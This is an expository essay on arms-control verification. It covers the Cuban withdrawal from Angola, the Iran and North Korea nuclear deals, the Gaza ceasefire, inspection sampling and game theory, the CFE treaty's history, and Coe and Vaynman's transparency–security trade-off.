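The plan nearly failed on its first day, 1 April 1989, when South African-led forces clashed with armed SWAPO guerrillas in northern Namibia. SWAPO had agreed to stop fighting but had not signed the accords. A week later, fewer than 1,000 members of the UN force had arrived. After nine days, 279 guerrillas and 23 members of the security forces were dead, according to official figures in South African History Online's *Namibia Factsheet* (1989). The two sides disputed when the guerrillas had entered the country, and therefore who had broken the ceasefire.

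The three governments restored it on 10 April with a declaration that let the guerrillas return to Angola through UN assembly points. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that South Africa later confined its forces to base for several days so that the guerrillas could leave. This small extra step was meant to repair the sequence, and the governments could add it partly because they already had a joint commission, with American and Soviet observers, to handle disputes.

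The next interruption came after UNITA, which had not signed the accords either, killed six Cuban soldiers in August 1989 and four more on 21 January 1990. Cuba and Angola then suspended the withdrawal. In a statement sent to the UN, the Cuban government blamed the United States for arming UNITA and demanded a satisfactory explanation (Alarcón de Quesada, 1990, *Letter dated 25 January 1990 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba*). It also pointed out that 31,179 of the 33,000 soldiers due home by April had already gone.

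The *Agreement Between the Government of the Republic of Cuba and the Government* (1988), in the English text published by USIP, allowed Cuba and Angola to change their obligations after "flagrant violations" of the three-party accord. This clause probably did not apply, since neither UNITA nor the United States was a party to that accord. But the suspension let Cuba respond to the attacks without abandoning the withdrawal. The last South African troops had left Namibia in November 1989, so South Africa could no longer respond to the suspension by keeping them there.

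Cuba resumed the withdrawal and finished it on 25 May 1991, five weeks early. It had been behind schedule at the start of October 1990, although the United Nations later described departures as running slightly ahead. The United Nations' *Rapport du Secrétaire général sur la Mission de vérification des Nations Unies* (1991) records that 14,165 Cubans left between 1 October 1990 and the end of the withdrawal, so only 35,835 can have left before then, about 2,200 fewer than the timetable required. Cuba made up the shortfall, and nobody treated it as a reason to end the agreement.

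### What the UN counted

The UN sent 70 military observers to Angola, seven from each of ten countries. Teams of eight watched the ports of Luanda, Cabinda, Lobito and Namibe and the airport at Luanda around the clock, while two mobile teams checked other places. The observers recorded Cubans who arrived as well as those who left, including soldiers going on leave or for medical treatment, according to the United Nations' *Rapport intérimaire du Secrétaire général sur la Mission de vérification* (1989). Only the difference counted, so Cuba could not meet its target by flying out soldiers and then replacing them. By the end of March 1989, a net 4,624 Cubans had left, well above the 3,000 due.

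The retreat northward needed a different check, because soldiers who moved within Angola did not pass through a port. Angola and Cuba gave the UN a list of places that Cuban troops had left, and the observers visited all of them, plus two unlisted places chosen by their commander. They found no Cubans at any of these places, according to the United Nations' *Informe del Secretario General sobre la Misión de Verificación* (1989). The same report put total departures at 25,510 by 31 October, when the schedule required 25,000.

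By the end the observers had counted exactly 50,000 net departures, the number in the agreement. Like the count of missiles leaving Cuba, this count could not show whether any had stayed behind. But the UN received no reports of remaining Cuban soldiers, and a force large enough to matter would have been hard to hide from UNITA, which was fighting in the same country.

The withdrawals succeeded partly because Cuba and South Africa both had reasons to go home. The war was expensive for both, and each government could tell its public that it had won. That gave Cuba a reason to finish withdrawing when South Africa could no longer force it to. The withdrawals did not end the war between Angola's government and UNITA, which the accords had left out, as Country Studies' *Regional Accord* points out. Those two sides made peace in 1991 but were fighting again the next year.

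### Iran, 2013: an exchange that both sides could undo

The Angolan timetable ended with concessions that would have been hard to reverse. By contrast, the Joint Plan of Action, which Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed in November 2013, was a temporary freeze. It was to last six months at first, while they negotiated a permanent agreement.

On 20 January 2014 Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%. Power reactors generally use fuel below that level, while weapons need about 90%. Iran had roughly 200 kilograms enriched to nearly 20%, which it could have brought to weapons grade much faster. It agreed to dilute about half of this stock and convert the rest to an oxide, a form less convenient for further enrichment. It also stopped installing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and suspended the main work on a reactor at Arak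 that could have produced plutonium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day and gained access to the workshops that made centrifuges.

In return, the six powers suspended some sanctions, including those on petrochemicals and gold, and promised no new nuclear sanctions. They also let Iran recover $4.2 billion of its oil revenue from foreign banks, in eight instalments of $450 million or $550 million between February and July 2014. One instalment depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran had diluted half of the required uranium, and another on the IAEA confirming that it had diluted all of it.

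Most of these terms were reversible. Iran kept about 19,000 centrifuges and could have resumed enrichment to 20% fairly quickly, and the other governments could have restored the sanctions. Iran could not immediately undo the dilution, and the six powers could not recover the money, but neither side had to risk much at once. The whole $4.2 billion was about 4% of the roughly $100 billion that American officials said Iran held abroad and could not freely use.

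Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, called the plan a "historic mistake" because Iran had gained relief without dismantling a centrifuge. If Iran had only wanted time and money, it could indeed have taken both and then restarted. But the daily inspections would probably have revealed a restart at a declared site quickly, and the six powers would then have lost one instalment at most.

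The IAEA reported each month that Iran was doing what it had promised. In late 2014 it also reported that Iran had fed uranium into a new type of centrifuge at a research plant. The United States objected, Iran stopped, and the exchange continued. The two sides extended the plan twice, with further payments, until they concluded the permanent agreement in July 2015. The prospect of that agreement, which offered Iran far more sanctions relief, was the lasting benefit in the model. The agreement later broke down, and UN sanctions returned in September 2025.

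### North Korea, 1994: the largest payment came last

The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994, began with a freeze too. North Korea shut down its reactor and its plutonium plant at Yongbyon, stopped building two larger reactors, and let IAEA inspectors watch the sites. About 8,000 spent fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for perhaps five weapons, went into sealed cans. The United States agreed to provide 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and arrange for an international group to build two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003.

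The oil came in instalments, but the reactors were to come all at once at the end. Before their key nuclear parts arrived, North Korea had to let the IAEA establish how much plutonium it had made. It would finish dismantling its old plants only when the new reactors were complete. This order protected the United States from delivering reactors to a state that still had a secret stock of plutonium, but any delay in building the reactors also postponed North Korea's most important concessions.

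The reactor project fell years behind, and workers didn't pour the first concrete for the reactor buildings until August 2002. Two months later, American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, which could give it a bomb without using the frozen plants. The Framework banned enrichment only indirectly, by committing North Korea to an earlier agreement with South Korea that prohibited it. North Korea denied the American claim that it had admitted to the programme. The oil shipments stopped that November, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

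Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, put most of the blame on unequal determination. They argue that North Korea's leader believed his regime was at stake, while Washington moved from threats to inducements after signing. This helps explain why North Korea risked cheating, but the schedule also weakened its reasons to comply, because the reactors were to come so late that it could reasonably doubt it would ever receive them. The freeze still kept the plutonium plants closed for eight years. Whether that was worth the oil depends partly on how many weapons North Korea would have built otherwise, which nobody can know.

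### North Korea, 2007–2008: when verification was due

China, Japan, Russia and South Korea joined the next attempt, known as the six-party talks. In September 2005 the six governments adopted the principle of "action for action", and in 2007 they agreed on phases for applying it. North Korea would first shut Yongbyon and readmit inspectors in return for 50,000 tons of fuel oil. It would then disable the main plants and declare all its nuclear programmes in return for another 950,000 tons of oil or equivalent aid. The United States would also begin removing North Korea from its list of states that sponsor terrorism. North Korea would dismantle the plants and give up its weapons in a later phase.

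North Korea closed Yongbyon in July 2007 and began disabling it that autumn. It delivered its declaration in June 2008, six months late, and the next day blew up the reactor's cooling tower on television. The demolition was easy to verify, but North Korea gave up little because it could rebuild the tower.

The six governments then disagreed about checking the declaration. The United States would not take North Korea off the list until the two sides had agreed on how to verify it. North Korea answered that it had delivered what the second phase required and that verification belonged to the third. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, had acknowledged in June that her government was moving verification from the third phase to the second. She had a good reason, since a declaration that nobody can check is worth little. But North Korea also had reason to object, because the United States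 was adding a condition to a step after North Korea had done its part in exchange for it.

In August North Korea stopped disabling its nuclear plants, and in September it removed the IAEA's seals at Yongbyon. An American envoy then returned from Pyongyang with what he considered an understanding on verification, part of it oral, and on 11 October the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Washington believed the understanding allowed inspectors to take samples, which could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. In November North Korea said it had agreed only to site visits, documents and interviews.

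The talks failed in December 2008 over a written text of the inspection rules. North Korea left them in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, and tested a second nuclear weapon in May. The Bush administration had already removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, the main American reward for that phase, in exchange for inspection terms that the two sides understood differently. Negotiators could have reduced this risk by making the inspection rules a numbered step with its own deadline and reward. But they would have had to do so in 2007, and North Korea might have refused.

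### Gaza: disarmament and withdrawal wait for each other

The Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 began with a fast exchange that each side could check within hours, and left the harder one for later. Under a 20-point plan that President Donald Trump announced on 29 September, Israel pulled back to an agreed "yellow line" and kept slightly more than half of Gaza. On 13 October Hamas, the Palestinian movement that had governed Gaza, released the last 20 living hostages, and Israel released nearly 2,000 Palestinian prisoners and detainees. Returning the bodies of dead hostages took until January 2026.

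The rest of the plan links Israeli withdrawal to the disarmament of Hamas. An international force would take over areas as Israel left them, according to "standards, milestones, and timeframes" that Israel, the United States, the force and the guarantors still had to agree on. Independent monitors would supervise the disarmament. Israel could keep troops in a strip along the edge of Gaza until the territory was secure from a renewed threat. The Security Council endorsed the plan and authorised the force in November 2025.

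Hamas was not among the parties that would set the milestones, although these mainly concerned its weapons. Its side of the exchange was also harder to reverse. Israeli troops could return to an area within hours, whereas fighters who had given up their rifles might be unable to defend themselves against Israel or Palestinian rivals. Israel feared that Hamas would hide some weapons, wait for the army to leave and then rearm. After the attack of 7 October 2023, few Israelis were willing to take that risk.

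In December 2025 Bassem Naim, a senior Hamas official, said the movement could discuss "freezing or storing" its weapons during a long truce. Israel wanted the weapons gone permanently. A neutral party might hold the stored weapons, as Algeria had held Iran's money, but that party would need to be strong enough to refuse both sides. That same month Israel's army chief, Eyal Zamir, called the yellow line a new border, which gave Hamas another reason to doubt that disarming would bring a withdrawal.

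If Hamas refuses, the plan allows the international force to take over areas already free of Hamas and reconstruction to begin there. This would stop Hamas from blocking everything, but it could leave Gaza divided for years. Washington announced the second phase in January 2026 without having settled how Hamas would disarm, and several governments that considered sending troops did not want those troops to take weapons by force. At the end of February, Hamas still had its weapons and Israel still held about half of Gaza.

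## Designing the inspections

People who design inspections start with the violations they worry about and ask what signs each would leave, because some are much easier to detect than others. Seventy observers could check the Cuban withdrawal from Angola because 50,000 soldiers had to leave through a few ports and an airport. Anyone checking whether Hamas had disarmed would have to look for rifles, which can be hidden under a floor.

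### From the violation to the method

If a treaty limits tanks, a state could break it by keeping too many at a declared base, hiding some elsewhere, or building new ones. Inspectors would find surplus tanks at a base by counting the vehicles there. Hidden tanks need large sheds, fuel and guards, which satellites might photograph. New tanks have to leave a factory, where inspectors could count them.

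| Possible violation | Sign it leaves | Method that suits it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digging new missile silos | Earthworks and concrete | Satellites | Little detail about what goes inside |
| Keeping extra tanks at a declared base | More vehicles than the state reported | Data exchange and routine visits | The host can move vehicles before a visit |
| Hiding tanks at an undeclared place | Traffic, fences and guards | Satellites or informants, then a challenge visit | The host may refuse or delay |
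| Making banned missiles in a factory that makes permitted ones | Large containers leaving the gate | Permanent presence | Staff have to stay for years |
| Leaving soldiers behind in a withdrawal | Too few departures | Counting at exits | Soldiers who stay never pass the counters |

Satellites cover a whole country, but they cannot see through roofs. By the 1980s they were no longer enough, the American colonel Stephenson Page writes in *Conventional Forces in Europe* (1990), because weapons had become smaller and more mobile, and many could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Negotiators responded by adding data exchanges and on-site inspections. A state can lie in a data exchange, but it has to give figures for each base, which inspectors can check.

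Stationing inspectors permanently at a site makes sense when the evidence appears there only briefly. Under the INF treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, from 1988 to 2001. The factory still made a permitted missile with a stage that closely resembled part of the banned SS-20, so the inspectors checked anything leaving the gate that was big enough to hold an SS-20.

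In a challenge visit, inspectors ask to see a place they find suspicious, whether or not the host has declared it. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft (2014) calls these visits possibly the best tool for finding illegal objects, but adds that states have rarely used them, partly because a request looks like an accusation. Inspectors also need some reason to pick one place over another. In Ifft's examples, that reason often comes from outside the inspection system. A dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and the Soviet Union's illegal anthrax production came to light after a leak killed people nearby.

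### How often to look

Suppose a state that stops complying needs 180 days to gain an important advantage, and its rival needs 120 days to respond. Inspectors then have 60 days to find the violation and convince their government. An annual visit could easily come too late. A visit every 30 days would always come in time, but a host that knew the date could hide the evidence beforehand. If the inspectors instead had a 1 in 30 chance of arriving on any given day, the host could not prepare, but there would be a 13% chance that nobody came within the 60 days.

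If breakout would take only days, verification requires what SIPRI calls surveillance (systematically watching a place), not just reconnaissance (a mission to look for something specific). The International Atomic Energy Agency conducts surveillance with tamper-proof cameras in nuclear plants, which are cheaper than resident inspectors but work only at plants the agency knows about.

### How many places to visit

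Inspectors can rarely visit every site, so they take a sample. Suppose a state has declared *N* sites, *D* of them contain a violation, and inspectors choose *n* at random. If a visit always reveals a violation, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only innocent sites. For a state with 200 declared sites, the formula gives these chances:

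| Sites in violation | 20 visited | 30 visited | 40 visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 56% | 68% |
| 10 | 66% | 81% | 90% |

Inspecting a sample of sites works well against violations that have to be widespread to matter. A state that wanted several hundred extra tanks would probably have to spread them over many bases, and inspectors would probably find some. Sampling works badly when one site could hold enough nuclear warheads to change the military balance.

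Inspectors can also visit a site with a violation and miss it. If they notice violations only half the time, the chance that 20 visits will catch a state with 10 violating sites falls from 66% to about 40%. More suspicious inspectors would miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms. If each visit to an honest state had a 5% chance of producing a mistaken accusation, 20 visits would produce at least one 64% of the time. *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, an American analysis made before the 1990 treaty on conventional forces, treated this trade-off as a policy decision. Governments had to choose a target probability of detecting a violation and an acceptable probability of falsely accusing the Warsaw Pact before anyone could calculate the number of visits.

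The formula covers only declared sites. If a state keeps all its surplus tanks in an undeclared warehouse, inspectors could visit all 200 declared sites and find nothing. Routine visits still make such cheating harder, because the state has to guard, supply and maintain the hidden tanks away from its ordinary bases, and satellites or informants may reveal that activity.

### An opponent who adapts

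The formula also assumes that violations stay in place while the inspectors choose where to go. But a government that worked out the inspectors' habits would cheat where they seldom went. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) treat inspection as a game between an inspector and a party that may want to break the rules, and look for the plan of visits that would persuade that party to comply.

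Suppose inspectors can visit only one of two bases. The inspected state would gain 30 from an undiscovered violation at the large base or 10 from one at the small base, and it would lose 30 if caught at either. If the inspectors always visit the large base, the state can cheat at the small one and gain 10. If they choose at random, with a 60% chance of visiting the large base, the state loses 6 on average wherever it cheats, so it does better to comply.

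The inspectors can announce the 60% rule, as long as they keep each day's choice secret. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it. But the calculation depends on the penalty, and if the penalty is close to nothing, no choice of visits will deter the state.

### Europe, 1990: one design for 22 states

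The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) combined most of these methods. Sixteen NATO states and six Warsaw Pact states signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, after earlier talks in Vienna had failed because the two sides could not agree on how many soldiers each had. The full text is in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993).

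The treaty limited five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals, and defined them by features an inspector could check. A battle tank, for example, weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn full circle. The parties also listed existing models by name, and could update the list without amending the treaty. Each alliance had the same ceilings:

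| Equipment | Ceiling for each alliance | Most that one state could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The limit on a single state mattered mainly to the Soviet Union, which could hold no more than about two-thirds of its group's tanks. Within each group, the members divided the ceiling among themselves and told everyone the result. A state could later raise its maximum with 90 days' notice, but if this would put the group over a ceiling, another member had to lower its own. NATO members used this freedom to pass newer tanks from Central Europe to allies such as Greece and Turkey, which scrapped older ones.

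Overall ceilings would not have stopped either side from massing its whole force in Germany, so the negotiators added zones, most of them nested inside one another. These were the limits on equipment in active units, again for each alliance:

| Area | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, the Low Countries, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary | 7,500 | 11,250 | 5,000 |
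| The same, plus Britain, France, Italy, Denmark and four western Soviet military districts | 10,300 | 19,260 | 9,100 |
| The same, plus Spain, Portugal and the Moscow and Volga-Ural districts | 11,800 | 21,400 | 11,000 |
| The flanks: Norway, Iceland, Greece, Turkey, Bulgaria, Romania and four other Soviet districts | 4,700 | 5,900 | 6,000 |
| Whole treaty area | 16,500 | 27,300 | 17,000 |

The first area in the table lay inside the second, and the second inside the third. An army could therefore move tanks away from the old front line in Germany without breaking a limit, but could move them toward it only if the area they were entering was below its limit. The flanks had a separate limit so that tanks leaving Central Europe would not collect near Norway or Turkey.

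Each alliance could keep another 3,500 tanks, but only in storage, behind a fence with no more than three gates. A state had to give 42 days' notice before taking any out, apart from a small allowance for repairs. It could still use stored tanks in a long war, but they would be of little use in a surprise attack.

### Destroying the surplus

States above their limits had to eliminate 25% of the surplus within 16 months of the treaty taking effect, 60% within 28 months and all of it within 40 months. No state therefore had to eliminate its whole surplus before seeing whether others had started.

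The treaty allowed four ways to destroy a tank: cutting it up, blowing it up, crushing it, or dropping a steel wrecking ball on it. A state using a wrecking ball had to keep dropping it until the hull had cracked in at least three places and the turret in at least one. A state cutting up a tank had to sever the gun barrel within 100 millimetres of the breech, along with other parts that would be difficult to repair. States could also convert some vehicles to civilian use, put them on display or use them as targets.

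The host could not refuse inspectors who came to watch vehicles being destroyed, and these visits did not count against any quota. Inspectors could record serial numbers or mark the vehicles beforehand, then check the wreckage, which made it hard for the host to present the same tank twice.

### Quotas, notice and refusals

The treaty's unit of inspection was usually a brigade, regiment, storage site or airfield. Each state had to accept visits to 20% of its units in the first 120 days, while other states checked the baseline. The quota was 10% in each of the next three years, 20% in the 120 days after the reductions ended, and 15% a year from then on. For a state with 200 units, these quotas correspond to the columns in the sampling table. If ten of those units were in violation, inspectors would miss all ten about a third of the time with a 10% quota and about a tenth of the time with a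 20% quota.

A team of up to nine inspectors gave at least 36 hours' notice that it was coming but did not say which sites it would inspect. It named the first site between one and 16 hours after arriving in the country, and the host normally had to get the team there within nine hours. A regiment could hide a few tanks in that time, but it would struggle to hide a hundred without anyone noticing the traffic. The host had to say where any vehicles missing from a declared site had gone, and if more than 15% were missing, the inspectors could look for them there.

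Inspectors could not insist on entering a room whose only door was two metres wide or less, since a tank would not fit through it. Hosts could cover sensitive equipment if they declared any weapons underneath that were subject to limits. Under these rules, inspectors lost little useful information about tank numbers, and armies worried about spying could accept inspections more easily.

For challenge visits, a team could choose an area of up to 65 square kilometres anywhere in the host's part of the treaty zone. But the host could refuse if it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no equipment limited by the treaty. An accepted challenge also used up one of the routine inspections. These terms were weak because a state with something to hide could refuse without technically breaking the treaty. After a refusal, though, the other side would still have known where to point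 its satellites, which states had promised not to interfere with.

The quotas also had to stop a state from asking its allies to use up its whole quota with lenient inspections, so the treaty limited each party to five inspections a year of any member of its own group. To spread the work, no state could carry out more than half of another's annual quota. However, *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* shows mathematically that fixing the distribution of inspections in advance can waste a good deal of effort. When a few visits reveal little and many reveal much more, concentrating on one party chosen at random is sometimes better. But few governments would have signed a treaty that might direct all the inspections at their own country.

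### What the inspections achieved

States began applying the treaty in July 1992, and it entered into force that November. By the first review conference, in May 1996, they had destroyed or otherwise eliminated more than 58,000 pieces of equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine had missed the November 1995 deadline. NATO later counted more than 3,500 inspections, nearly 1,000 of them after the second review conference in 2001.

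Members of the two old alliances also began to inspect together. Between the start of 1993 and June 1994, NATO countries led 83 multinational teams into Eastern Europe, and guest inspectors from former Warsaw Pact states soon joined such teams routinely. The German general Heinz Loquai, quoted by FAS, recalled that their hosts were at first puzzled to see the guests.

The treaty's largest gap was that it did not cover territory east of the Urals. The Soviet army moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment there, according to FAS, almost as many as all the parties together later eliminated. Most of the equipment left before the signing, so moving it broke no rule. The Soviet Union pledged in 1991 to destroy or convert 14,500 of the pieces there by the end of 1995, but other states could not inspect the work and had to rely on what FAS describes as visible evidence. Russia had not finished by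 May 1996, when it promised to do so by 2000. Although the weapons survived, they were farther from Western Europe, so the move lengthened the warning time before an attack.

The Soviet government also claimed that the treaty did not cover equipment belonging to its naval infantry and coastal defence units. Other states saw this as a way to shelter army weapons from the treaty. Inspectors could count the tanks, but they had no authority to decide whether the treaty covered them. Diplomats settled the dispute in June 1991. The Soviet Union accepted a limit of 933 tanks for these units and agreed to eliminate the same number on top of the reductions it already had to make, with similar terms for artillery and armoured vehicles.

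Inspection failed in places that governments had lost control of. For example, Armenian forces held Nagorno-Karabakh, which was legally part of Azerbaijan, and inspectors could not reliably establish what equipment was there. Inspectors had similar trouble in the breakaway regions of Georgia and Moldova. The treaty relied on a host government to escort the inspectors and answer for what they found, and these regions had no government that both sides accepted.

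### The flanks, and the states that changed sides

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union that December, so one of the two groups with equal ceilings disappeared before the treaty took effect. The successor states divided the Soviet share among themselves. Russia's part of the flank limit was only 700 tanks in active units, for a zone that included the St Petersburg region and the North Caucasus.

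Russia began asking for higher flank limits in 1993, and at the end of 1994 it went to war in Chechnya, in the North Caucasus. It was still above the limits when the reductions ended in November 1995. In May 1996 the other parties agreed to remove several Russian regions and one Ukrainian region from the flank zone, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so some of the surplus was no longer in the restricted area. Russia also got three more years to comply. When a second war began in Chechnya in 1999, Russia exceeded the limits again and told the other parties. The inspections and data exchanges had worked, since nobody doubted the breach. The parties still had to make a political decision about whether to punish it, tolerate it or change the limit.

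NATO's enlargement created a different problem, because the treaty still counted Polish, Hungarian and Czech tanks with Russia's after the three countries joined NATO in March 1999. In Istanbul that November, the parties signed an Agreement on Adaptation that replaced the group ceilings with limits for each country, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. They noted in the text, published by the European security organisation OSCE, that total holdings had fallen below the original limits. The adapted treaty also tightened the rule on foreign forces, which would normally need the host state's "explicit consent" in advance, according to the Dutch official gazette Tractatenblad (2001).

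Russia had troops in Georgia and Moldova that neither host government wanted there permanently. At the same summit it promised to close two bases in Georgia by July 2001, negotiate about two others, and leave Moldova by the end of 2002. These promises became known as the Istanbul commitments. NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had fulfilled them. Russia replied that the promises were separate from the treaty, and ratified it in 2004.

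By then the delay was also hurting Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO that year, but the original treaty set no ceiling on forces in those countries because they had never been parties to it and it had no provision for admitting them. SIPRI's *Conventional Arms Control* records that NATO pledged not to deploy substantial numbers of heavy weapons in its new members, but that Russia felt increasingly disadvantaged. In 2006 Russia proposed applying the adapted treaty provisionally, before ratification, but the others did not agree.

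Each side had a reasonable complaint. Russia was carrying out a treaty built around an alliance that no longer existed, while the replacement treaty was being held up by conditions that were not in its text. But the replacement was meant to protect states from unwanted foreign troops, and Russia still had more than a thousand in Moldova. Russia had also agreed with Georgia in 2005 to leave that country by 2008, though the two governments disputed whether it had closed its base in the breakaway region of Abkhazia. More inspections would not have resolved the dispute over Moldova, because the Russian presence there was already known and the inspection rules gave no one the power to remove the troops.

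### Suspension, then withdrawal

President Vladimir Putin announced on 14 July 2007 that Russia would suspend its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, and the suspension began on 12 December. Russia stopped supplying data and receiving inspectors, and said the treaty's limits no longer bound it. Its official statement, reproduced by the Acronym Institute in Britain, said Russia had no plans for a "massive buildup" near its neighbours under the circumstances at the time.

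The other parties kept sending Russia their data for almost four years, hoping it would return. In November 2011 the United States and its NATO allies stopped, but continued to exchange data and inspections with the remaining parties. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014.

The CFE treaty's main purpose was to prevent a surprise attack with large conventional forces. In late 2021 satellites photographed Russian armoured units gathering around Ukraine, and the American government publicly warned of an invasion months before it came in February 2022. Inspectors could have added detail about the units, but Western governments already had enough warning. Losing the treaty's limits on Russian forces hurt Ukraine more than losing the inspections, because the limits might have made it harder for Russia to assemble the force without openly breaching the treaty. Russia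 could still have broken the limits, and the treaty did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine.

Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023. The same day, the NATO members that were parties to the treaty announced they would suspend it for as long as necessary. Because they suspended the treaty instead of withdrawing, they could resume the data exchanges and inspections without negotiating a new agreement.

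## How much inspection a state can accept

Russia admitted CFE inspectors for fifteen years and then stopped. More often, a government refuses inspectors during negotiations, and the other side has to guess why. The government may be planning to cheat, or it may fear what else the inspectors would see.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a theory on the second reason. Arming is expensive, and the two political scientists try to explain why rivals rarely avoid that expense by negotiating the same outcome, though they often could. They argue that fear of cheating is not a full explanation, because a state could remove that fear by opening every base and factory to inspectors.

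Coe and Vaynman argue that the inspectors would learn too much. Someone checking a base for banned missiles also learns where the guards stand and how well the permitted weapons work. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage it would rather use than give up. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

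### A deal without inspectors

In the model, state A wants to prevent state B from building new weapons. The two divide something they both value, such as territory or influence, over an endless series of short periods. In each period, B can secretly invest in weapons. Under a deal, A gives B a larger share than B could otherwise get, but stops doing so if it catches B investing.

Suppose B admits no inspectors, so A has to rely on spies and national technical means. A deal is then possible only if

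δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a gain in the next period is worth compared with the same gain now | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of investment gives B the new weapons | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance per period that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| S | What the two sides have between them under a deal, minus what they would have if it collapsed | 2 |
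| k | Cost to B of investing for one period | 0.05 |
| W | What B could expect from a war or arms race once it had the new weapons | 5 more than V |
| V | What B could expect if A caught it and ended the deal | 5 less than W |

The stake is worth 1 in each period, so all periods together are worth 1/(1 − δ), or 20. An S of 2 means the two sides would have only 18 between them without a deal.

The right side of the condition is B's temptation to cheat, which is 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.05, or 0.425. The left side is the most B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. A finds out if it detects the investment or if the investment succeeds, because the model assumes finished weapons become known at once. A cannot offer B more than S, because A would then do better by ending the deal. With these numbers the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so τ must be at least 0.137, or about 14% per period.

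That seems low, but B would run the risk again in every period. If B kept investing, A would catch it before it succeeded about 55% of the time. The requirement rises quickly when the weapons are easier to build or more decisive:

| Change to the example | Detection needed per period |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| λ doubles to 0.2 | 34% |
| S halves to 1 | 39% |
| W − V doubles to 10 | 42% |
| λ and W − V both double | 97% |

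For the same reason, Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of 100 nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban. One hidden bomb matters much less to a rival that has 100 of its own.

### What inspectors change

Inspectors raise τ. If they had no other effect, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however much B could gain by cheating. With perfect monitoring, A would know immediately if B armed and could respond as fast as it could without a deal. A would risk nothing by agreeing, and both sides would save the cost of arming.

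But inspections can also improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race. If the advantage is large enough, A will do better by attacking or outbuilding B than by continuing to reward it. B can foresee this and refuse the inspectors. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that A would do better to attack or outbuild B.

In the example, inspections must detect cheating at least 14% of the time. If B could safely allow a detection rate of up to 30%, the two sides could settle on any rate from 14% to 30%. If any rate above 10% would tempt A to attack, no rate works, and B arms even though both would prefer a deal. In Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, both states can arm and inspect each other, and a severe enough trade-off on either side prevents an agreement.

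The model assumes that both governments know these numbers. Real governments have to estimate them, and can misjudge how dangerous an inspection looks to the other side.

### Iraq after 1991

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three rivalries. For each, they looked for evidence of whether officials trusted their own intelligence to detect cheating and how dangerous they thought inspections would be. They then compared the results with the theory's prediction, which could be a deal without inspectors, a deal with them, or no deal.

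After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and sent an inspection body called UNSCOM. The United States could not rely on its own intelligence. Iraq had concealed its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

The United States was also trying to have Saddam overthrown. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The visits Iraq obstructed were mostly to places connected with Saddam's safety, such as his palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which had protected him and hidden the weapons programmes. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Most of this evidence comes from research by the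 political scientist Gregory Koblentz.

Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But American officials took its obstruction of inspections as a sign of hidden weapons.

The recordings and the pattern of blocked visits are good evidence of why Iraq resisted inspection. Coe and Vaynman's further claim, that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off, is harder to accept. From November 2002, under threat of invasion, Iraq gave new UN inspectors prompt access, including to palaces, but the United States still invaded four months later. The theory concerns permanent inspection, not a few months of access under threat, but a government that wants to remove its rival from power may not be satisfied by any inspection.

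### The great powers between the wars

Spies could see battleships under construction, so the Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a conscript who returned to civilian life was still a trained soldier. France would not accept limits on armies or air forces without inspections.

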